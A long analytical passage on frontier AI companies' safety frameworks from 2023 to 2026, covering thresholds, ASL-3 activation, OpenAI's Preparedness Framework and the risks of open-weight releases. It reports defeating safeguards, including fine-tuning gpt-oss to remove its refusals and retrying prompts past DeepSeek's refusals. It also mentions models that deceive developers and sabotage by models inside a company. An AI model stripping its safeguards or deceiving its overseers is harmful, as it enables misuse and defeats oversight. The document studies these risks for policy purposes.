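| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Every company kept a way to change its policy, but a third of them had no conditions for halting development. Among the ten Seoul signers on the list, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, and Cohere had none. By METR's count, six of the sixteen companies that pledged "not to develop or deploy" an intolerably risky model had a policy with conditions for halting both.

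This count may make some policies look stricter than they are, because METR recorded whether a policy had an element, not how demanding it was. Most of the policies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half cover automated AI research, while Cohere's deals with harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. The last three are serious, but a company can usually correct them after release, so it has less reason to promise never to release a model because of them.

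### Anthropic's revision of October 2024

Anthropic replaced its policy after thirteen months. It kept the overall promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how it would decide when they were needed.

Anthropic stopped treating autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stronger protections. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which a model would reach if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation, and Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then. It said it had chosen the threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought that level of ability called for ASL-3 protections.

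It also added a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by speeding up AI progress enough to fit two years of typical progress into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one would be roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35).

The larger change was in the evidence Anthropic required. In 2023 it had relied on tests specified in advance, with the board approving any changes. Staff now had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. They had to identify the most likely ways an attacker could use the model, show through tests that it lacked the necessary skills, show that skilled researchers could not draw those skills out of it, and forecast how much it might improve before the next round of testing. If they could not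 make the case, Anthropic would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

Requiring an affirmative case is in principle stricter than a fixed test, because an inconclusive result counts against the model. Fixed tests can also become outdated, and Anthropic said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. But outsiders can check a result against a fixed passing score, whereas an affirmative case depended on the judgment of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

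The revision made some of the consequences more concrete. If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standard or find an equally good temporary measure, it would withdraw a deployed model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready. Anthropic expected to need these steps rarely, because it could use temporary measures such as blocking some answers or storing the weights on an isolated network.

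A footnote in the October 2024 policy contained a more important concession. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy had reserved this kind of exception for something like a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, it described the old commitments as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description fits the 2023 policy much better than the October 2024 version.

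### A route to a pause, or permission to continue?

People who worried about AI disagreed about these policies from the start. METR hoped they would appeal both to those who wanted a moratorium and to those who thought it was too early to worry, because with accurate enough tests, developers would stop if dangerous abilities appeared and otherwise continue. Some supporters considered this more practical than the campaign for an immediate pause, which they thought lacked a coherent policy. METR also expected the policies to help governments, because by the time governments wrote binding rules, companies would have tried the tests and trained people to run them.

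Critics feared that the policies would replace stronger measures. Some readers worried that METR's proposal would be taken as an argument against regulation, or against an immediate pause if the world could achieve one. METR edited the proposal in response on October 26, 2023, a month after publishing it. It said that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks and that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It also acknowledged that its staff had differing views on pausing.

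The critics objected that a promise to stop at a threshold also gives a company permission to approach it. A retort in *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* sums up the plan as "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop when you get there". Whether that is fair depends partly on how reliable the tests are. METR itself warned that the science was very new and might not produce reliable warnings without constant false alarms. A company that overestimates its distance from the threshold could cross it before learning that it should have stopped. Stopping at that point would not undo a leak of the model's weights or harm that had already begun.

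A promise to stop also depends on whether a company would keep it while its rivals continued. METR suggested that a developer might carry on in some scenarios if it believed that others' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. This would at least make the danger public, but it means that even METR's original proposal did not guarantee a pause. Anthropic's public description was less qualified. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for such policies and called the commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of Anthropic's own policy.

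A later essay, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, asks what conditions people in 2020 would have set for a pause. It suggests that they would have called for one if models appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, so the essay concludes that companies should pause now. It is easy to choose conditions in hindsight that models have already met. Still, the argument identifies a real weakness, because a company can reconsider a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic's decision that early autonomous replication did not need stronger protections after all may have been correct, but critics had reason to watch for that kind of change.

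Supporters could answer that the alternative to these policies in 2023 was companies with no written limits, not a global pause. By that comparison the policies were an improvement, even if nobody yet knew whether a company would keep its promise when doing so was expensive. In October 2024 all of Anthropic's models were still under its ASL-2 safeguards. OpenAI had come closer to its limit. It had rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models medium, the highest score at which it allowed itself to release a model, because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats.

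## Policies rewritten and thresholds first reached, 2025

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework that kept only the High and Critical capability levels. OpenAI said the lower levels had played no operational part in its work. The 2023 framework had limited releases to models rated medium or below, but OpenAI would now release a model with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this a large retreat in the commitments but not a functional change, because OpenAI had always responded to high-risk models by adding safeguards. About three months later, both OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that they were treating as over a biological threshold.

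### How OpenAI chose which risks to track

OpenAI tracks a risk under the 2025 framework only if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
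- Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A chemical attack that killed 500 people could fall below the severity threshold, and OpenAI leaves such cases to its other safety measures. The last criterion, which Meta proposed first, comes closest to a test for irreversible harm, but the word "or" makes it broader, so a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid for a week can count even though engineers will repair the grid. The criterion excludes harm that builds up slowly and can be corrected along the way.

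This is probably why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It said only that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. thezvi concluded that the fifth criterion was the only technical reason to exclude persuasion, and accepted the reasoning behind that criterion, since a harm that people can deal with after it starts is less urgent. But thezvi objected that persuasion might stop people from dealing with the harm, because those whom a model has convinced will not want to undo the result.

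*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected other reactions. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Both can be right about the models of 2025. thezvi's objection concerns much stronger models, and a company that has stopped measuring an ability is less likely to notice when that ability becomes dangerous.

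OpenAI also moved several risks into a new group of "research categories", which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. One is nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI said nobody could fully study without classified information. Another is autonomous replication, which had been grounds for a critical rating in 2023. OpenAI said the ways autonomous replication could cause severe harm were not yet well enough understood.

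### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as amplifying existing paths to severe harm and Critical capability as opening unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

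A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a good mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it brings progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. OpenAI's example of that rate is a new generation of model every four weeks. thezvi pointed out that, under the second definition of Critical, at least three generations would pass before OpenAI knew it had reached the threshold.

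The requirements at High differ by area.

| Area | Security controls for the model | Safeguards against misuse, before external deployment | Safeguards against a misaligned model, before large-scale internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required | Required |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

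(A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would let it resume developing a Critical model, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

The weakest part of the High standard is its requirement to "sufficiently" minimize risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique, objected that this would be the right standard for any dangerous ability, so it conveys little about how much assurance OpenAI needs. The biological threshold is also vague, because it does not specify whether the model must be able to help nearly all novices or only one in ten thousand. The same critique found the new version better organized than the old one and better on misuse. In 2023 OpenAI had planned to check its safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model.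 A model can pass such a test by refusing direct questions but still help someone who tries to trick it. In 2025 OpenAI called that approach flawed and promised to test each safeguard separately.

Without a set standard, the Safety Advisory Group judges each case separately. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI asks it to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The company's leadership appoints the chair and members to one-year terms. Leadership also makes the final decision, so the group can advise against a release but cannot block it. OpenAI also weakened its written commitment to outside checks. In 2023 it promised that independent third parties would audit its results, a commitment that the critique says it ignored. In 2025 it promised outside evaluation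 only when it judged that a deployment called for it.

### The competitor clause

OpenAI's competitor clause lets it lower its safeguards if a rival has built a High or Critical system without comparable ones, even if the rival has not released it. OpenAI can lower them only in the capability area concerned. It must confirm the facts, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

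Goldman and Kahn summarized the clause more loosely, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause itself lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but not remove them. Critics still saw it as a bad sign. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took it to mean that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone".

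*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more favorable, although it doubted that OpenAI would really stay more protective than its rivals. It argued that a company with a legitimate way to lower its standards might find it easier to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. That is an advantage over quietly falling short. But rivals' models can also affect decisions outside the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' deployments when it makes an ordinary judgment about whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's conditions do not apply to that judgment, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments and may redact or summarize that reasoning.

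### Google DeepMind's version of September 2025

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on September 22, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also recommended a security level for each of Google's main critical capability levels, which the company had left open in 2024. The security levels come from a scale by the research organization RAND, and higher levels are meant to stop more capable thieves.

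| Critical capability level | What the model can do | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) uplift | Help people with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2 |
| Cyber uplift | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to do the same | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with the same result | 2 |
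| AI research acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates (judged by actual use) | 3 |
| AI research automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

Google described research on this risk as still at an early stage. It kept the risk in its policy but justified lighter security by noting that the harm would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself. This seems a better response to slower harm than leaving the risk out, because Google still has to test for the ability.

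If tests show that a model has reached a capability level for misuse, Google develops safeguards, tests them, and writes a safety case. An unnamed internal governance body must find the case adequate before any external launch. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google was extending these reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the AI research levels. Such models might act on their own inside the process that builds their successors. For misuse, however, Google requires the safety case only for external deployment. It can continue developing the model if the weights are secure enough.

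In its safety case, Google may also count a launch as low risk if another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, and it may accept weaker security for similar reasons. It did not commit to announcing such decisions or to keeping its protections stronger than the rival's, so OpenAI's clause was stricter in this respect. Google acknowledged that its assessments would "often involve some level of subjective analysis".

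### Claude Opus 4 and the biological threshold

The first real test of these policies came on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic compares what such people could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they have money and up to a year.

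Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests that stood in for parts of weapons work, including acquiring viruses. Its behavior in sessions with expert testers was more concerning, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Obsolete's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that someone could try to synthesize "something like COVID" and that the company's modeling suggested this might be possible. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved less and did not come near the threshold.

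None of this proved that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic said it had not decided whether the model needed the protections. Its policy did not require it to decide, because since October 2024 Anthropic had treated any model as over a threshold unless its staff could show otherwise. The company had predicted a long period when it could not show that models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either.

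That rule makes sense for this kind of harm. The only conclusive evidence that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon might be a novice who has made one. Waiting for proof could therefore mean waiting until a catastrophe, whereas Anthropic can remove unnecessary safeguards later. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says it might remove them if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. Anthropic had also begun preparing the protections after Sonnet 3.7, whose results suggested a later model might need them, so it did not have to stop and build them from scratch.

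The new safeguards focused on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's defenses across many questions. Experts had advised Anthropic that making such a weapon is a long process with many points of failure, so an attacker would need repeated help. Anthropic therefore did not set out to block requests for single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

Anthropic's main defense for Opus 4 was classifiers, separate language models that read what users send and what Opus 4 writes, and block dangerous answers as they appear. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems looked for attacks that had got through, and Anthropic paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. It aimed to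 strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of a new jailbreak being found. Vetted organizations with legitimate work in biology could get exemptions.

Testers still found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, though Anthropic said it had effective fixes for them. The classifiers also blocked some harmless requests and moderately increased the computing required.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. To get access, employees needed a physical security key, a stated reason, and time-limited approval from a second person. Anthropic also took the less common step of limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, for example, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second but would need more than 11 days at a megabyte per second, which gives the company time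 to notice. Anthropic called this control preliminary and had not yet set the limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

Before the release, Anthropic also had to rule out the next threshold, the ability to substantially help a state weapons program with moderate resources, and it said it had. But in 2023 it had promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third, and Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic's policy still had no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The March 31, 2025 entry in Anthropic's changelog records the end of the promise, which it describes as an unnecessary complication. By then Anthropic had described the next biological threshold and could test for it. But it had not published what safeguards a model beyond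 that threshold would need, so outsiders could not judge how prepared it was.

### A narrower security standard, eight days earlier

On May 14, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand, in what it called a minor revision. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic now excluded every employee working under a state's influence, and also "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as anyone who has ongoing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

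Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model. It considered a universal jailbreak more likely than theft to cause this, and thought the relatively few employees capable of stealing the weights did not change the risk much. For its threshold on automated AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the model inside the company, which does not depend on stolen weights.

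Critics objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered. If it covered most of the technical staff, it could also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminals commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account. The timing also made it unclear whether Anthropic could have met the old standard. Its policy required ASL-3 security as soon as it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold. If it reached that conclusion before May 14, it needed either security that met the old standard or an equally good temporary measure. It may have had one. Critics had no proof that Anthropic had violated its policy and no way to check whether it had.

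Anthropic's argument about likelihood is reasonable, but it leaves out reversibility. The company can fix a jailbreak in days or weeks, but it cannot recall stolen weights. Its activation report says that a thief could run the model without any monitoring, and would then have the unlimited access that its biological scenarios depend on. A less likely route to the same harm can deserve as much protection if nobody can close it afterwards. The change to the standard may have had less effect in practice than its wording suggests, because the second-person approval applies to the employees whom the standard now excludes. But it certainly changed how much Anthropic had to show before it could call its security adequate.

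### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so for any launch. The agent could carry out multi-step research, operate a web browser, run code and use a customer's files, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI's web page on the release, *ChatGPT agent system card*, says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

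Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the agent appeared riskier than earlier models on certain tests. But a blog post titled *ChatGPT Agent* found the agent's performance similar to that of o3, which OpenAI had released in April without treating it as High. If the post is right, OpenAI classified two models of roughly equal ability differently. It may have become more cautious, or it may have thought that the agent's tools made the same knowledge more dangerous.

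OpenAI activated the safeguards its framework requires for High models. It also extended the controls from Operator, its earlier browsing agent, to account for more users and the ability to run code, and limited the code tool's network access. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested the system externally, and OpenAI offered rewards for reports of biological risks, according to the entry *ChatGPT Agent* in the AI Agent Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised the company for classifying the system as High without definitive evidence and for its continuous monitoring. But the framework also calls for High security controls, and the blog post *ChatGPT Agent* noted that OpenAI did not say whether it had them in place.

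Anthropic had a written rule that a model counted as crossing the threshold if the company could not rule it out. OpenAI's policy called only for a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, and the company chose to err on the side of caution. It made the same choice for gpt-5-thinking in August and described it in almost the same words in *GPT-5*. A habit like this can become a norm, but OpenAI could have decided the other way without breaking its policy.

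Even with a written threshold, a company must judge whether it can rule out that a model has crossed it. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it found it increasingly difficult to be sure that its models were below the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It did not treat them as over the threshold, but relied on assessments that it admitted were more subjective than it would like. It also promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each later model that was clearly more capable.

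### Did the thresholds change what was released?

The precautions mostly changed how the companies released their models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI withheld the model that triggered them. The public got a version of Anthropic's Opus 4 that blocked certain answers, while vetted laboratories could get one with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's policy also nearly ruled out publishing the model's weights or letting untrusted customers fine-tune it without supervision, but the company had not been publishing its models' weights before.

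It is harder to know what the companies would have done without written policies. thezvi thought that every precaution in OpenAI's framework was also good business, and saw no sign that the company was accepting a commercial loss for safety. Anthropic has a better claim to have accepted one, since its classifiers used computing power and annoyed some legitimate users. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its explanation of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic says the ASL-3 rule pushed it to build increasingly accurate classifiers. The order of events supports the company's account, because Anthropic published the requirement in 2023 and had the classifiers ready when a model first needed them.

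Each company judged for itself that its safeguards were ready on launch day, so the promise to hold a model back remained untested. Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet the week before.

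## Open-weight releases, which cannot be recalled, 2025 to 2026

The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI put on their riskiest models in 2025 work only while the company runs the model on its own servers. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of them. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the developer can no longer detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards when people find holes in them, control who has access, or withdraw the model. Classifiers no longer protect the model either, because anyone who runs a copy can leave them out. For a model with dangerous abilities, AISI calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

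A model's trained refusals are included in the released weights, but they are easy to remove. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed them from the company's own open model, gpt-oss, with a little extra training that rewarded answers to unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

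Often an attacker doesn't need to retrain the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks that AISI gave it, but a few repeat attempts got around the refusals. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

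Legitimate users also benefit from the developer's loss of control over released weights, because they can run the model privately, adapt it, and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

### Filtering the training data

Before release, a developer can still filter dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning that material, whereas refusal training teaches it not to use what it has learned.

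In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological threats from the training data, then tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments), very roughly the text of 2,000 books. The filtered models resisted attack better than the alternatives in all cases but one. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text weakened other safeguards but left the filtered models' scores on the biological tests unchanged. Attacks on a model's internal representations worked surprisingly well in one type of test. Combining filtering with other safeguards gave stronger protection.

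OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way, and found no substantial difference in biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a subject from half the usual material. Filtering also can't stop a user from connecting the model to a search engine, and OpenAI had found that web browsing substantially improves scores on its biology tests.

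Hacking ability is probably harder to filter out, since it depends heavily on general programming skill that developers want to keep. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

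### Meta's frameworks and the Muse models

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models since 2023, so its limits on release mattered more than those of companies that kept their weights private. Its first safety framework, from February 2025, used outcome-based thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that a developer using this approach starts with outcomes it considers intolerable, then works out how someone could use a model to cause them. One intolerable outcome for Meta was the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills.

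Meta rated a model High if it gave significant help toward such a scenario but did not make it possible to carry out. Meta would then have to reduce the risk before releasing the model externally. A model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario. If Meta could not mitigate that risk, it wrote, "we will stop development".

"Uniquely" makes this a demanding test. A model could make an attack far easier without uniquely enabling it, if the attacker could have succeeded another way. Once one company has published a model that enables an attack, it is hard to argue that the next model does so uniquely. A forum post titled *Meta Frontier AI Framework* also describes the bar for hacking outcomes as very high and the proposed mitigations as unpromising.

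Meta replaced this framework on April 8, 2026, with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Under the new framework, Meta rates a model High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, a lower threshold than uniquely enabling one. It rates a model Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta also added loss of control to its list of catastrophic risks.

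The new thresholds are therefore broader, but Meta softened its language about stopping. Where it had promised to stop development, it now promises to implement the measures in a table. In another passage, it still commits to continuing work on a Critical model only if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and the same condition applies to deploying a High model. Read strictly, this should prevent Meta from publishing the weights of any High model unless its safeguards still work after outsiders fine-tune it. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk makes the decision.

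Meta launched Muse Spark on the day it announced the framework, and kept the model's weights private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from Meta's open-source strategy. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the company's safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", its own chatbot. That conclusion doesn't cover publishing the weights, because a chatbot's safeguards include controls that the company runs itself.

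Meta returned to open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model derived from Muse Spark. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg called in an accompanying essay for removing hurdles so that American open models could be the best in the world. On October 15 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reported that Meta had given the model extra safety training because outsiders can modify open models, and that it passed release criteria based on Meta's Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The extra training may help with casual misuse, but OpenAI's experiment suggests that a capable attacker could undo it.

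Meta kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Keeping the best model private also has commercial advantages, so it is hard to tell how much the framework influenced the decision.

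### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model in the summer of 2025. On July 12 it put off the release indefinitely, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to run more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. It released gpt-oss in two sizes in August.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the company tried to answer before release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

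Other developers had usually reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this only measures the model as released, which attackers can change. The researchers therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI used its best internal training methods for this and did not publish the resulting models.

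For biology, the researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals, trained it to use a web browser, and gave it expert material. They also had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into laboratory protocols to train gpt-oss to find them. They compared the resulting model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
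|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

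The fine-tuned model still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. Most of its improvement came from browsing and removing refusals, which are probably among the easiest changes for a real attacker to make.

Fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated company networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network could not.

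OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after this training. SecureBio helped run the external biology tests. OpenAI thanked SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang for their feedback on the project, but made the final judgment itself.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, but the result in biology was closer to the High threshold than it sounds. In July, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High, although one outside analysis found it about as capable as o3. If that analysis was right, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was not far below a system that OpenAI had considered dangerous enough for its strictest safeguards. Caution with ChatGPT agent meant adding filters and monitoring, but the same degree of caution with gpt-oss might have meant not publishing the weights.

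The researchers also acknowledged that they might not have elicited the model's full capabilities. Their training dataset was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can keep improving their methods as long as copies of the weights exist, so a worst-case estimate from August 2025 may become too low even if the model does not change.

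### If a similar model is already public

OpenAI's question about other open models is an example of the marginal-risk argument for release. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, publishing another adds little danger, and withholding it mainly deprives legitimate users of its benefits. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do so little after publishing the weights.

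The inability to recall a model is normally a reason for more caution. Treating it as a reason for less makes sense if the comparison is with another open model, because nobody can recall that one either. The argument is much weaker if the comparison is with a closed model like o3. OpenAI can patch o3's safeguards and ban people who misuse it, so an open model of equal ability adds a risk that did not exist before.

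Even comparisons between open models are uncertain. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models to make them dangerous, so it may have underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But a new model could be more useful to an attacker than its scores suggest if it is easier to run or makes fewer things up. The added risk also depends on the release date. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on July 11, a day before OpenAI announced its delay. If a developer waits a month, its model may add less risk because someone else has published first.

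Wallace and colleagues warned that small improvements can also add up. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous once it scores 20 points higher on some test than the current best open model, and each new release improves on the previous best by four points, about gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. Each developer could accurately say that its model added little. The fifth release would reach the dangerous level, and nobody could withdraw any of the five.

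The remedy is to also measure absolute risk, against a baseline that does not rise with each new model. OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. In its 2026 framework, Meta asks whether people could cause the same outcome "without access to general-purpose AI". Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued. They thought safe releases would then require new techniques to prevent harmful fine-tuning, as well as investment in society's defenses.

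### How long one company's restraint lasts

When a company withholds a dangerous model, the benefit lasts until someone else publishes the weights of a similar one. By late 2026, most estimates of that delay were between three and seven months.

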